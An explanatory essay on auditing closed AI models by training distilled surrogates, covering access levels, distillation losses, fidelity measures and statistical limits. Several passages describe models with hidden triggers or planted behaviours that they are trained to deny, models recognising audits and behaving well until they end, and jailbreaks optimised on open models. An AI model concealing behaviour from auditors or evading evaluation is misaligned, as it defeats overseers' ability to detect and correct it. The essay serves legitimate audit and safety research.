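# Can External Auditors Evaluate Closed AI Models Through Distilled Surrogates?

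## What an outside auditor can see, and how an imitation model is made

The developer of a closed AI model withholds its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and lets outsiders use it only through an interface that takes a prompt and returns an output. The leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed. An outside auditor, such as a regulator or a university group, can often do little more than send the model prompts and read its outputs.

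Distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's outputs, may offer a way around this. The auditor collects many of the closed model's answers, trains an openly available model to imitate them, and runs the safety tests on the imitation. The closed model is the *original* and the imitation is its *surrogate*; distillation researchers call them teacher and student.

Whatever the auditor finds this way is a fact about the surrogate. Its value as evidence about the original depends on the *audit claim*, the statement about the original that the auditor wants to support. For example, a copy that is good evidence for the claim "This model helps with fewer than 1% of requests for malware" may be poor evidence for the claim "This model has no hidden trigger that switches off its safeguards." A *direct test*, one run on the original, avoids this problem, so it helps to know which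 claims direct tests can support.

### What evaluators measure, and with what access

Safety evaluations measure capabilities (what a model can do when someone tries to get it to) and propensities (what it tends to do when nobody is pushing it). Evaluators who can't see a model's internals judge both from its outputs. They write prompts, often build a software environment with tools and a task, and grade what the model does. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in frontier models, lists eliciting behaviour in this way among the prominent black-box techniques. The result is usually a rate, such as the share of harmful requests that the model answered. A low rate on a capability test is ambiguous because the model may lack the skill, it may have refused, or the evaluator may have prompted it poorly.

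How much of that ambiguity an evaluator can resolve depends on their access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator queries the model and reads its outputs, sometimes with the reasoning that preceded them. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities behind each word or some of the activations, and may include fine-tuning (further training) on the evaluator's own data. White-box access gives the evaluator access to everything, including gradients, which show how a small change anywhere in the network would change the output. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the terms differently. Its grey-box investigator has the logs, system prompts and tool-call records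 of a deployed system but can't see the model's internals. Its typical black-box investigator is an external regulator called in after an incident.

Most third-party evaluations use black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Charnock and colleagues distinguish some evaluators who have even less, with no access before release, and must test the commercial product like any customer. The product's safety filters can hide what the underlying model is able to do, and its query limits can leave the sample too small for a statistically significant result.

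### What comes back through the interface

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a score, called a logit. A formula called the softmax turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities,

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the system draws the next token from them. The customer sees the tokens drawn. The probabilities hold far more information about the model, and some interfaces do return a few of them, as logarithms. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred models, returned log probabilities for the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens at each position. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and all the xAI models on offer were among them. The numbers were not perfectly stable: over two weeks of sending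 GPT-4.1 the single letter "x", the log probability of a given token wandered around its average.

Log probabilities have since become harder to get from the models an auditor would most like to examine. The migration instructions in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* list them as an unsupported parameter, along with temperature, which controls how random the draws are. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, the interface that lets Claude models handle requests written for OpenAI's software ignores requests for log probabilities and always leaves that field of the response empty. The evidence for Google is thinner and comes from a forum thread, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*. J_Kvt reported there that the feature worked for Gemini 2.5 Flash but not for 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, and the reply was that the lack of support was intended for all 3.X models.

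Auditors also have little access to the reasoning trace, the intermediate reasoning that current models write out before they answer, though they would learn a good deal from it. Anthropic's *Thinking* documentation states that no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can get a summary written by a different model or an empty field, and on several recent models, prompts that try to elicit the reasoning in the answer itself may trigger a refusal. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide, written for GPT-5.5, likewise describes access only to summaries, along with a count of the reasoning tokens used. Google's app-development platform Firebase documents "thought summaries" for Gemini, synthesized from the raw thoughts. A surrogate trained on what these interfaces return therefore learns from final answers, or at best from another model's paraphrase of the reasoning.

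### Making the surrogate

The first step is to choose a set of prompts, which determines what parts of the original's behaviour the surrogate can copy. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (Hasan, 2026) uses 5,000 prompts designed to cover ten categories, including coding, summarization, ambiguous requests, conflicting instructions and questions near the boundary of what a model should refuse. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses 200,000 prompts from a public collection of real conversations. Real conversations show what people ordinarily ask, but may contain very little of what a safety auditor cares about. When the number of prompts was limited, Hasan found that choosing those where the surrogate and original still disagreed did not consistently beat random sampling balanced across the categories.

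The auditor then sends each prompt $x$ to the original model and stores the answer $y$. Chi and colleagues collected their answers from GPT-5-Chat, a closed OpenAI model that was current at the time, and limited each answer to 1,536 tokens in training.

The auditor then fine-tunes an open model that can already hold a conversation, training it further on the stored pairs. Chi and colleagues used Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and went through the data three times, in about 2,400 updates. Hasan used a method called LoRA, which takes less computation. It freezes the open model's own weights and trains a small set of added ones. With either method, much of the finished surrogate comes from the open model, so the auditor has to remember that an interesting behavior may come from there rather than from the closed model.

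Training means adjusting the surrogate's parameters $\theta$ to make a number, the loss, as small as possible. In *text-only distillation* the auditor has nothing but the sampled answers, and the loss is the negative log-likelihood of those answers under the surrogate:

$$L_{\text{text}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_t \log q_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $q_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the surrogate gives the answer's $t$-th token, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the surrogate gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability was 0.01. In the standard method, as *SODA* (2026) describes it, the sum covers only the answer's tokens, so the surrogate is trained to answer like the original but not to write users' prompts.

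*Probability distillation* uses the original's whole distribution $p$ over the next token. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, summed over positions and over every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$L_{\text{prob}}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_t \sum_v p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{p(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{q_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

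It is zero only when the two distributions agree at every position. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to Hinton and colleagues (2015), and the text-only kind to Kim and Rush (2016).

Suppose that at some point in an answer, the original would write "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1. Probability distillation trains the surrogate on both numbers, while text-only distillation trains it on one sampled word, most likely "yes". Even if the auditor asks ten times, there is a 35% chance that "no" never appears ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). With unlimited samples the two methods would converge, because the average text-only loss equals the divergence plus a constant that doesn't depend on the surrogate. With a finite budget, the missing probabilities matter more for rarer behaviours.

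An outside auditor can usually do only text-only distillation. Ishmam and Marino (2026) write in *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* that every method that uses the original's next-token distribution is unavailable when the original is closed. Chi and colleagues add that even if a provider released the probabilities, the two models may split text into different tokens, and then their distributions would not line up position by position. An interface that returns the top 20 log probabilities gives the auditor part of the distribution, but the auditor must still decide how to handle the rest of the vocabulary.

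Researchers have found ways to make text more useful for training a surrogate. Chi and colleagues train a discriminator network to tell the original's answers from the surrogate's, and reward the surrogate for answers that the discriminator scores highly. Ishmam and Marino, working with agents that operate a web browser, have the original find the first mistake in a failed attempt and rewrite the steps from there on. These methods serve developers who want a small model that performs well, whereas an auditor wants one that behaves like the original. Ishmam and Marino, for example, have the original write its corrections in the *surrogate's* style, which makes them easier to learn but would be an odd choice for an auditor.

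The same caution applies to the published scores, which measure the quality of answers and are weak evidence of fidelity, meaning how closely the surrogate's outputs match the original's. On Chi and colleagues' main test, with GPT-4o as the grader, GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7. The largest Qwen surrogate scored 50.6 after plain text-only distillation and 52.1 with the discriminator, but the same Qwen model had scored 50.0 before training on any of GPT-5-Chat's answers.

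### Why an auditor would want one

The most obvious advantage of a surrogate is that an auditor can test it on many more prompts. If an auditor draws $n$ prompts at random from the relevant population and sees no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly $3/n$. Putting that limit below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean answers, and many more if the auditor wants separate figures for different languages or types of request. Collecting that many answers may be slow or impossible through a rate-limited commercial interface, but an auditor can run a surrogate on their own machines for little more than the cost of electricity.

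An auditor can also inspect a surrogate's internals. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare black-box testing to biology without a microscope. With deeper access, they write, evaluators could break activations down into features a person can interpret, push the model's internal state in a chosen direction and watch the behaviour change, or use gradients to look for input patterns that set off a hidden response. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors. An auditor can run all the techniques that need internal access on a surrogate, but it is much harder to tell whether what they find also exists in the original.

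Evaluators fine-tune a model briefly on harmful tasks to test whether it already had a dangerous skill that its refusals concealed. This gives a better upper bound on capability than prompting does. Few providers would let an outsider fine-tune a flagship model, but an auditor can fine-tune a surrogate without anyone's permission.

External auditors may also have little time with a model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. The model may later change or become unavailable. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and flagged likely changes at several providers. Users usually have no practical way to check that an endpoint still serves the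 same model. Where the provider's terms allow someone to make a surrogate, it stays fixed after training, so other researchers can repeat the audit on the same surrogate.

Auditors already use stand-ins on a small scale. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model examined medical risk predictors, some with deliberately planted flaws, and fitted a surrogate to each. The surrogates' log-odds differed from those of the audited models by 0.126 on average. A risk predictor that returns a single number is far easier to copy than a chatbot. In a looser approach, *Proxy Confidence* (2026) uses a small open model's token probabilities to judge the actions of a closed agent that exposes none of its own.

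### Simulators and emulators

Other sciences have long used fast approximations of systems that are slow to run. *Diagnostics for Stochastic Gaussian Process Emulators* (Baker, Challenor and Eames, 2019) uses *simulator* for a complex computer model of a real process and *emulator* for a fast statistical model trained on the simulator's runs. Climate science is the classic example. A climate model might have three uncertain settings, including how readily clouds form, and a single run might take weeks on a supercomputer, so researchers cannot try every combination. Following a rule of thumb cited by Baker and colleagues, they make ten runs per setting, thirty in all, then fit an emulator to the results and use it to predict the warming at thousands of combinations they never ran. The usual choice of emulator, a Gaussian process, gives a best guess and a range of uncertainty, which normally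 widens with distance from the completed runs.

An auditor uses a surrogate much as a researcher uses an emulator of a simulator. Each relies on a model that is easier to run than the original, fitted to a limited number of the original's outputs, to predict its response to inputs that nobody has tried on it. Statisticians have developed methods for checking an emulator against new simulator runs before anyone acts on its predictions. These methods extend to simulators that, like language models, can return different outputs for the same input.

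## The argument from the copy to the original, premise by premise

Suppose an auditor trains a surrogate of a closed model, sends it 50,000 requests for malware and finds that it complies with 0.4% of them. To report this figure as a fact about the original, the auditor has to argue roughly as follows:

1. The surrogate matches the original on the inputs where the auditor compared the two.
2. The match extends to the inputs that the audit uses.
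3. The match extends to the property that the audit measures.
4. The original has not changed since the auditor copied it.

If all four premises are true, the result on the surrogate holds for the original too.

Tan, Caruana and colleagues used this argument in *Distill-and-Compare* (2018) to audit risk scores such as COMPAS, a proprietary prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend. They couldn't query the scoring software, but they had records of people it had scored, so they trained a transparent model to reproduce the scores and read from that model how much each feature counted. They checked the method on a published formula that scores police stops in New York for the chance of finding a weapon. The formula uses three features, with weights of 3, 1 and 1. The surrogate recovered those weights and gave every other feature a weight of zero.

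COMPAS was harder to audit through a surrogate. A statistical test suggested that the records lacked one or more features that COMPAS used, and no surrogate can properly reproduce the effect of a feature missing from its data. A closed chatbot may pose the same problem if its provider adds a hidden system prompt or retrieves documents before the model answers.

### How each premise can fail

The auditor can get the initial comparison wrong by testing the copy on its own training data. An emulator inevitably gets its training runs right, as mogp-emulator's *Procedure* for validating emulators points out, so modellers compare it with the simulator on a separate set of runs. A fine-tuned language model doesn't reproduce its training answers perfectly, but it will usually do better on them than on anything else. The auditor may also compare only overall rates, even though two models can each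 refuse 5% of requests and have no refusals in common.

Even if a surrogate closely matches the original on prompts like those it was trained on, it may not match on the audit's inputs. Safety audits tend to use inputs outside the range that the training prompts cover (their *support*). If an auditor trains a surrogate on everyday conversations and then attacks it with jailbreaks, its agreement with the original on everyday conversations is weak evidence of how the original would respond to those jailbreaks.

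A surrogate can also match the original in one respect and not in another. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), a surrogate of a medical model acquired its fluency but not its refusals, and gave instructions for weaponizing botulinum toxin that the original consistently withheld. An auditor who trusted this surrogate would have raised a false alarm about the original. A surrogate can also lead an auditor to miss something the original does. Mansurov and colleagues planted a trigger that made the originals refuse 99 to 100% of prompts containing it, but their text-only surrogates refused about 1%.

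Finally, the provider may update the model the week after the auditor collects its answers, in which case the surrogate copies a version that customers no longer use.

### What the surrogate can contain

Everything in a surrogate comes from the original's answers to the auditor's prompts, the base model, or the training procedure. So if two closed models gave the same answers to those prompts, the auditor would get the same surrogate for both. On any other prompt, the surrogate's answer is a guess at the original's answer that assumes the patterns in the collected answers continue.

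*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyzes the worst case, in which a safe model and an unsafe one behave identically except when a trigger is present. If the trigger appears in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the prompts the auditor samples from, the chance that $m$ random prompts all miss it is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. With a trigger in 1 of 10,000 prompts and a budget of 5,000 prompts, the number Hasan used, that chance is about 61%. When this happens, the auditor's data contain no examples of the trigger, so no amount of training on the data will recover it.

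The same reasoning limits how well anyone can estimate the failure rate in real use. For the worse of the two models, the expected error is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m,$$

where $\delta$ is the share of real-world inputs that contain the trigger and $L$ is how much worse the model does on them, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the trigger is in 20% of real inputs and always causes a failure, an auditor with the budget above will be off by at least 3 percentage points on average. Choosing prompts cleverly doesn't necessarily help. Srivastava constructs triggers so that every new query has the same small chance of hitting one, whatever the auditor has learned so far.

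People who build emulators can fairly reply that they make the same kind of assumption and still get useful results. Bastos and O'Hagan (2009) warn that inferences from an emulator are invalid unless it correctly represents the simulator, so they recommend testing it before using it. An auditor can do the same by holding back some prompts of the kind the audit will use, sending them to the original, and checking whether the surrogate predicted the answers. If it did, the auditor has some reason to trust the assumption for prompts of that kind.

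The reply seems right for claims about typical behaviour but less convincing for rare exceptions, because a random sample of held-back prompts will probably miss them too. Emulators also have an advantage because of the physics they approximate. A climate model's predicted warming usually changes gradually as a modeller changes the cloud settings. We can rely less on AI systems to change gradually. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) notes that AI systems have a long history of failures triggered by very subtle features of the input.

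### Five claims an audit can make

How much of the argument an auditor needs depends on the audit claim. Here are five common ones, with malware as the running example.

| Audit claim | Example | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| An average failure rate | "The model complies with fewer than 1% of malware requests." | All four premises, but the match only has to hold on average |
| The existence of a failure | "This prompt gets the model to write malware." | None of the premises, once a direct test confirms the failure |
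| The absence of a failure | "No prompt gets the model to write malware." | All four premises, with a match on every input the claim covers |
| The reason for a behaviour | "The model refused because the prompt contained the word 'exploit'." | All four premises, with a match in reasons as well as answers |
| A capability that further training could bring out | "After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the model could write working malware." | All four premises, with a match in how the two models respond to training |

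A surrogate's failure rate can match the original's even when the two respond differently to individual requests, because the errors can cancel. If the surrogate complies with 30 requests that the original refuses, and refuses 30 that the original complies with, its failure rate is still the same.

Claims about reasons are harder to support, since two models can give the same answer for different reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven existing models in pairs on yes-or-no questions. One model's leaning towards yes or no typically accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, but the figure fell to 45% for how much each sentence of the prompt mattered. It concludes that a surrogate's validity should be "measured rather than assumed", and measured for the claim in question. An auditor explaining the original's answer to a particular prompt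 can check that the surrogate gives the same answer, which establishes the premise about inputs but not the one about reasons.

Latent capabilities are the hardest of the five to copy because the original's ordinary answers may barely show them. If the original refuses every malware request, the surrogate learns from its refusals and gets no examples of malware. If the surrogate can write malware after the auditor fine-tunes it, the skill may have come from its base model. If it can't, the original may still have the skill. There is some evidence for this second problem from unlearning, which is training meant to remove a capability. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues in which distilling an "unlearned" model into a fresh one did not transfer its latent capabilities. Fine-tuning such a surrogate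 would not bring out the capability, though fine-tuning the original might.

### Searching for a failure and certifying that there is none

An auditor who finds a prompt that makes the surrogate write malware can send the same prompt to the original. If the original also writes malware, the auditor has shown that the prompt works on it, regardless of how good the surrogate is. One query may be enough, but if the original writes malware on only 10% of attempts, the auditor needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

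Engineers already search for failures in this way. *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (Menghi, Nejati and colleagues, 2019) presents ARIsTEO, a tool that looks for inputs on which a simulated machine breaks its requirements. It fits a fast surrogate to a few runs of the simulation, searches the surrogate for a failure, and runs the failing input on the simulation. If the simulation doesn't fail, the tool adds the result to the surrogate's training data and searches again. On five public test models, ARIsTEO found 24% more violations than a standard tool that searched the simulation directly, and took 31% less time.

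People who attack language models do something similar. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, then leading models, were prompts that researchers had optimized on an open model before trying them on the closed one.

When an auditor uses a surrogate to search for failures, better fidelity means fewer queries to the original. If random prompts expose a failure in the original once in 10,000 attempts, and one in 50 failures found on the surrogate also occurs in the original, the auditor needs only 1/200 as many direct tests per real failure, even though 98% of the surrogate's failures are false alarms. The danger is that the auditor will report the surrogate's failures without testing them on the original. In Liu and Yang's *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model that audited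 medical risk predictors found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but it also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check against the audited models, 60% failed the check. Most of those described real but small irregularities, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model.

An unsuccessful search tells the auditor much less. When ARIsTEO reaches its limit without finding a violation, it returns a null value, which only means that the search ended. For black-box tests in general, Casper and colleagues write that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything without additional assumptions. Running many more queries on a surrogate doesn't get around this, as a little arithmetic shows. For any population of prompts,

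$$P(\text{original fails}) \le P(\text{surrogate fails}) + P(\text{original fails and surrogate does not}).$$

Suppose the auditor runs a million prompts on the surrogate and sees no failures. By the $3/n$ rule, the first term on the right is probably below 3 in a million. The auditor can estimate the second term, how often the original fails where the surrogate doesn't, only by testing the original directly. If neither model fails on 1,000 random prompts, the second term could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. The limit for the original is therefore about 3 in 1,000, which is what the 1,000 direct tests would have shown without a surrogate. To claim a lower limit, the auditor has to assume that the two models also agree on prompts that weren't tested.

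The number of direct tests an auditor needs depends on how rare the failure is. For a trigger that appears in 1 of 1,000 inputs, Srivastava calculates that an auditor needs 2,996 random queries for a 95% chance of hitting it and 4,606 for a 99% chance. Running that many queries is feasible, but random queries almost certainly won't find a trigger phrase that nobody would type by accident.

### Cheap queries and scarce access

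The comparison with emulators fails because emulators replace slow simulations, whereas closed language models are quick and cheap to query. An industrial satellite simulation that Menghi and colleagues tested takes about 84 minutes to simulate a single day. A thousand runs in sequence would take 58 days, so a fast stand-in is worth some loss of accuracy. Climate models can be even slower. A closed language model typically answers a short prompt in seconds, for a few cents or less. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of the kinds of access that auditors need, says that this makes AI systems well suited to black-box audits and that the results are faithful to the system under audit.

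Making a surrogate also uses up queries. Chi and colleagues trained theirs on answers to 200,000 prompts. If an auditor drew that many prompts from the population of interest and found no failures in the original's answers, the auditor could put the failure rate below about 1.5 in 100,000 from those answers alone. Training a surrogate on them would be an odd, less direct way to estimate the same rate.

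In some audits, however, queries are scarce. Tests of AI agents can run for hours, providers limit how fast customers can send queries, and an external auditor may have only a week with the model. The auditor is then in much the same position as a climate modeller.

Usually, though, auditors lack access to the original's internals and to fine-tuning, which no number of prompts can provide. The best reason to make a surrogate is that it offers a substitute for this access. But auditors want the access largely to study the reasons for the original's behavior and its latent capabilities, where matching outputs are the weakest evidence that the two models are alike.

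### The case for surrogates and the case for deeper access

The best argument for surrogates starts from a weakness of direct tests. A capable model with bad aims might recognise an audit and behave well until it was over. Prasanna and colleagues of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, propose distilling such a model into a weaker one, which they call distillation for incrimination. They hope the weaker model will inherit the bad aims without the skill or inclination to hide them.

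No existing model evades audits reliably enough for a full test, so Prasanna and colleagues used 14 stand-ins from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of models with planted behaviours that their makers trained them not to admit. One of the behaviours is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers collected each model's answers to ordinary chat prompts and trained a surrogate on them. Under the most direct of three questioning styles, the originals admitted their planted behaviour 22% of the time and the surrogates 65%, with each surrogate measured at the point in training where it did so most often.

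A *control student*, trained in the same way but on the answers of a model with no planted behaviour, tests whether distillation alone makes models say strange things about themselves. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, it confessed at most 1.5% of the time. For the other two, the figure was 16.5%, compared with at least 97% for the corresponding surrogates.

This result doesn't depend on the four-premise argument. The surrogates were useful because they were *unfaithful* to the originals, confessing to behaviours that the originals mostly denied. The control supports the inference, since surrogates confessed often when the original had the behaviour and rarely when it didn't, so a confession is evidence that the original has it. The auditor also learns what to look for and can then test the original for it directly.

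The experiment also weakens the worst-case argument about triggers, which assumes that a model with a hidden behaviour is otherwise indistinguishable from a safe one. Removing every answer that displayed the planted behaviour left the number of confessions about the same, so the originals' seemingly innocent answers must have carried some trace of it.

An outside auditor would struggle to repeat this. The main surrogates learned from the 20 most likely tokens at each position, which leading providers no longer return, and training on text alone generally produced fewer confessions. The surrogates also started from the same base model as the originals. When Prasanna and colleagues used a smaller base model instead, the confession rate dropped from 65% to 18%, below the originals' own rate. For now, the method looks more useful to a developer auditing its own model, or to an outside auditor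 if the developer provides an earlier version of the model.

Advocates of deeper access would say that this proves their point. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. With black-box access, an auditor can only collect answers to liberal and conservative users and look for pandering. With access to the internals, the auditor can train a classifier to detect the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics, which is better evidence that it doesn't pander to them than any number of sample answers. The same test on a surrogate would provide that evidence only about the surrogate. Tlaie and Farrell similarly argue that a model's behaviour can vary with how a company deploys it, and that external testing can't cover every deployment. An evaluator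 with access to the internals could look for latent capabilities independently of how the model is deployed.

They can also argue that developers could solve the access problem themselves, without a surrogate. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces that would let auditors run white-box tools on a model without obtaining its weights. They also describe secure rooms at the developer's offices, and compare this on-site access to the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities.

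The evidence that deeper access helps auditors find hidden behaviour is more mixed than this suggests. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI investigator look for the planted behaviours with various tools. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts by chatting alone, and in 52 to 58% with the three best black-box tools, which use a second model to write many varied prompts. Tools that read or altered the models' internals did worse than those three, and one lowered the success rate to 22.3%. However, the study used a single investigator built on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and its task was to identify a behaviour that was certainly there. The results are evidence against the view that only deeper access will find hidden behaviour, but they provide little evidence on whether an auditor without such access can rule that behaviour out or assess a latent capability.

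Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors get full access to a mock version of the model, develop their tests on it, and submit the tests to be run on the real one. An auditor's own surrogate could serve as the mock version. The developer would have to agree to run the tests on the original, including any that need gradients or fine-tuning, and send back the results. If the surrogate were a poor copy, the auditor would write worse tests, but the results would still be about the original.

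## How closely the copy matches the original

An auditor who draws conclusions about the original model from a surrogate starts from a match between the two on the inputs where they were compared. A surrogate can match the original well on one measure and badly on another. Two models can also agree without either being a copy of the other. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) give the example of two independently trained models, one right 75% of the time and the other 95%, which must agree at least 70% of the time.

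### Four measures of fidelity

The simplest measure is agreement on the top answer. Write $p(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the original gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $q(y \mid x)$ for the surrogate's. Over $n$ test prompts,

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_y p(y \mid x_i) = \arg\max_y q(y \mid x_i)\right],$$

which is the share of prompts where the two models have the same most probable answer. This works for multiple-choice questions, and for free text once a grader has reduced each answer to a label such as "complied" or "refused".

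An outside auditor sees sampled answers rather than the most probable ones, so the original model can answer the same request differently each time. Suppose it complies with some request 90% of the time. Two of its answers then match with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. A surrogate that always complies matches the original with probability 0.9, so it scores higher on agreement than a second sample from the original would, even though it has lost the refusals.

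*Staged Semantic Distillation* (Niu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an original model agrees with itself. The original, a DeepSeek model playing the traders in a simulated stock market, repeated each of 1,998 buy-or-sell decisions about 20 times. A new decision matched the recorded one 93.7% of the time when the model kept its earlier written analysis of the market, but only 78.6% when it wrote a new analysis first. The surrogate scored 91.0% and 72.5% under the same two conditions. Its second score is only 6.1 percentage points below the original's, but it should also be compared with the 50% that a program that always bought would have scored on this scale.

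The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which probability distillation minimizes, also measures fidelity when averaged over the test prompts. It compares the models' whole distributions over answers. Suppose the original complies with a request 40% of the time and the surrogate 1% of the time. Both usually refuse, so they agree on the top answer, but the divergence is about 1.2, compared with zero for a perfect copy. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) makes the general point that measures based on decisions can look good even when the underlying probabilities differ substantially.

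An auditor without the original's probabilities can't compute this divergence, but can still compute the probability the surrogate assigns to the original's answers, which is a useful check. The probability the original assigns to the surrogate's answers is a less reliable check. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) reports that one training method produced surrogates that repeated themselves endlessly. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so these surrogates could appear closer to the original as they got worse.

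Researchers often compare free-text answers by semantic similarity. A separate model turns each answer into a vector, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. The score is the average cosine similarity between the two models' embeddings. It can stay high when answers differ only in wording, but it may also stay high when they differ in ways that matter to an auditor. Hasan gives the example of a medical assistant that keeps the main answer but drops the accompanying warning.

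Hasan's own measure, borrowed from cryptography, is the *distinguishing advantage*. A judge, usually another model, reads an answer and guesses whether the original or the surrogate wrote it. The advantage is the judge's accuracy minus one half, so it is 0 for a judge that does no better than chance and 0.5 for one that is always right. The figure holds only for a given set of prompts, kind of judge, number of queries and amount of computation.

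### How 99.9% agreement can miss every failure

Suppose the original writes malware in response to 10 of 10,000 prompts and refuses the rest, while the surrogate refuses all of them. The two models agree on 99.9% of the prompts, but the surrogate reproduces none of the original's failures. A program that refused every prompt would have the same agreement rate.

High agreement is still useful for some audit claims. If two models get the same label on 99.9% of prompts, their failure rates can differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. That is close enough to support a claim that the original complies with fewer than 1% of malware requests, but not a claim that it complies with fewer than 1 in 10,000.

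One remedy is to calculate agreement separately for the prompts on which the original failed. In the example, agreement on those prompts would be 0 out of 10. But a random test set of 1,000 prompts has about a 37% chance of containing none of the original's failures.

### What a judge's accuracy implies about failure rates

Unlike the other measures, the distinguishing advantage can give an upper limit on how much the two models' rates of any behaviour differ, including behaviours nobody had thought to test. To calculate that limit, an auditor would need to know how well the best possible judge could tell the models apart.

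To see why, draw prompts at random from the population that the audit is about. Let $P$ be the resulting distribution of prompt-and-answer pairs when the original answers, and $Q$ the distribution when the surrogate does. A grader who looks for some behaviour, such as writing malware, in effect marks out a set $A$ of pairs that count as showing it. The original's rate is then $P(A)$ and the surrogate's is $Q(A)$. The *total variation distance* between the models is the largest difference in rates over all possible sets:

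$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_{A}\,|P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

By definition, the rate of any behaviour can differ between the copy and the original by at most this distance. *GLOBE* (2026) uses the distance to compare next-word predictions and gives an equivalent form based on graded scores instead of sets. The same limit therefore applies to the difference in average score when a grader scores each answer between 0 and 1.

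Now show a judge one pair, which is equally likely to come from either model. Let $B$ be the set of pairs that the judge attributes to the surrogate. The judge is right about the surrogate's pairs with probability $Q(B)$ and about the original's with probability $1 - P(B)$, so

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac12 Q(B) + \tfrac12\left(1 - P(B)\right) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\left(Q(B) - P(B)\right).$$

The best possible judge chooses $B$ to make the last difference as large as it can be, which is the total variation distance. The best advantage is therefore half that distance. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) has the equivalent result for programs that try to detect AI-written text: even an ideal detector that knew both distributions perfectly would make errors wherever they overlap. Putting the two steps together,

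$$|P(A) - Q(A)| \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = 2 \times \text{best advantage}.$$

An advantage of 0.05 means that the best judge is right only 55% of the time, but it still allows a gap of 10 percentage points between the surrogate and the original. If the surrogate complied with 0.4% of malware requests, the original might comply with 10.4%.

This is a worst case, because the judge may be telling the models apart by their bullet points, and their malware rates could be identical. An auditor who only cares about malware can hide such differences by showing the judge the prompt and the grader's label but not the answer. Hasan defines such a test for refusals, warnings and other policy decisions. It gives a tighter limit, but only for the labelled behaviour.

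Applying the limit to rare failures also requires many answers. To get the allowed gap down to 0.1 percentage points, the auditor would have to show that the best judge is right no more than 50.05% of the time. Measuring even one judge's accuracy that precisely would take about 3.8 million answers, half of them from the original. With those 1.9 million answers from the original, the auditor could estimate a failure rate of 0.4% directly, to within about 0.01 percentage points.

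A more basic problem is that nobody has access to the best possible judge. If a trained judge is right 55% of the time, the best judge is right at least that often, and possibly much more. A trained judge can therefore prove that two models differ but can't certify that they match. In Hasan's results, a judge built on the language model RoBERTa was right only 49.9% of the time, so it could not tell a Llama surrogate from its original. Another judge, built on the smaller DistilBERT, was right 54.5% of the time about the same pair. An auditor who had used only the RoBERTa judge might have reported a perfect match.

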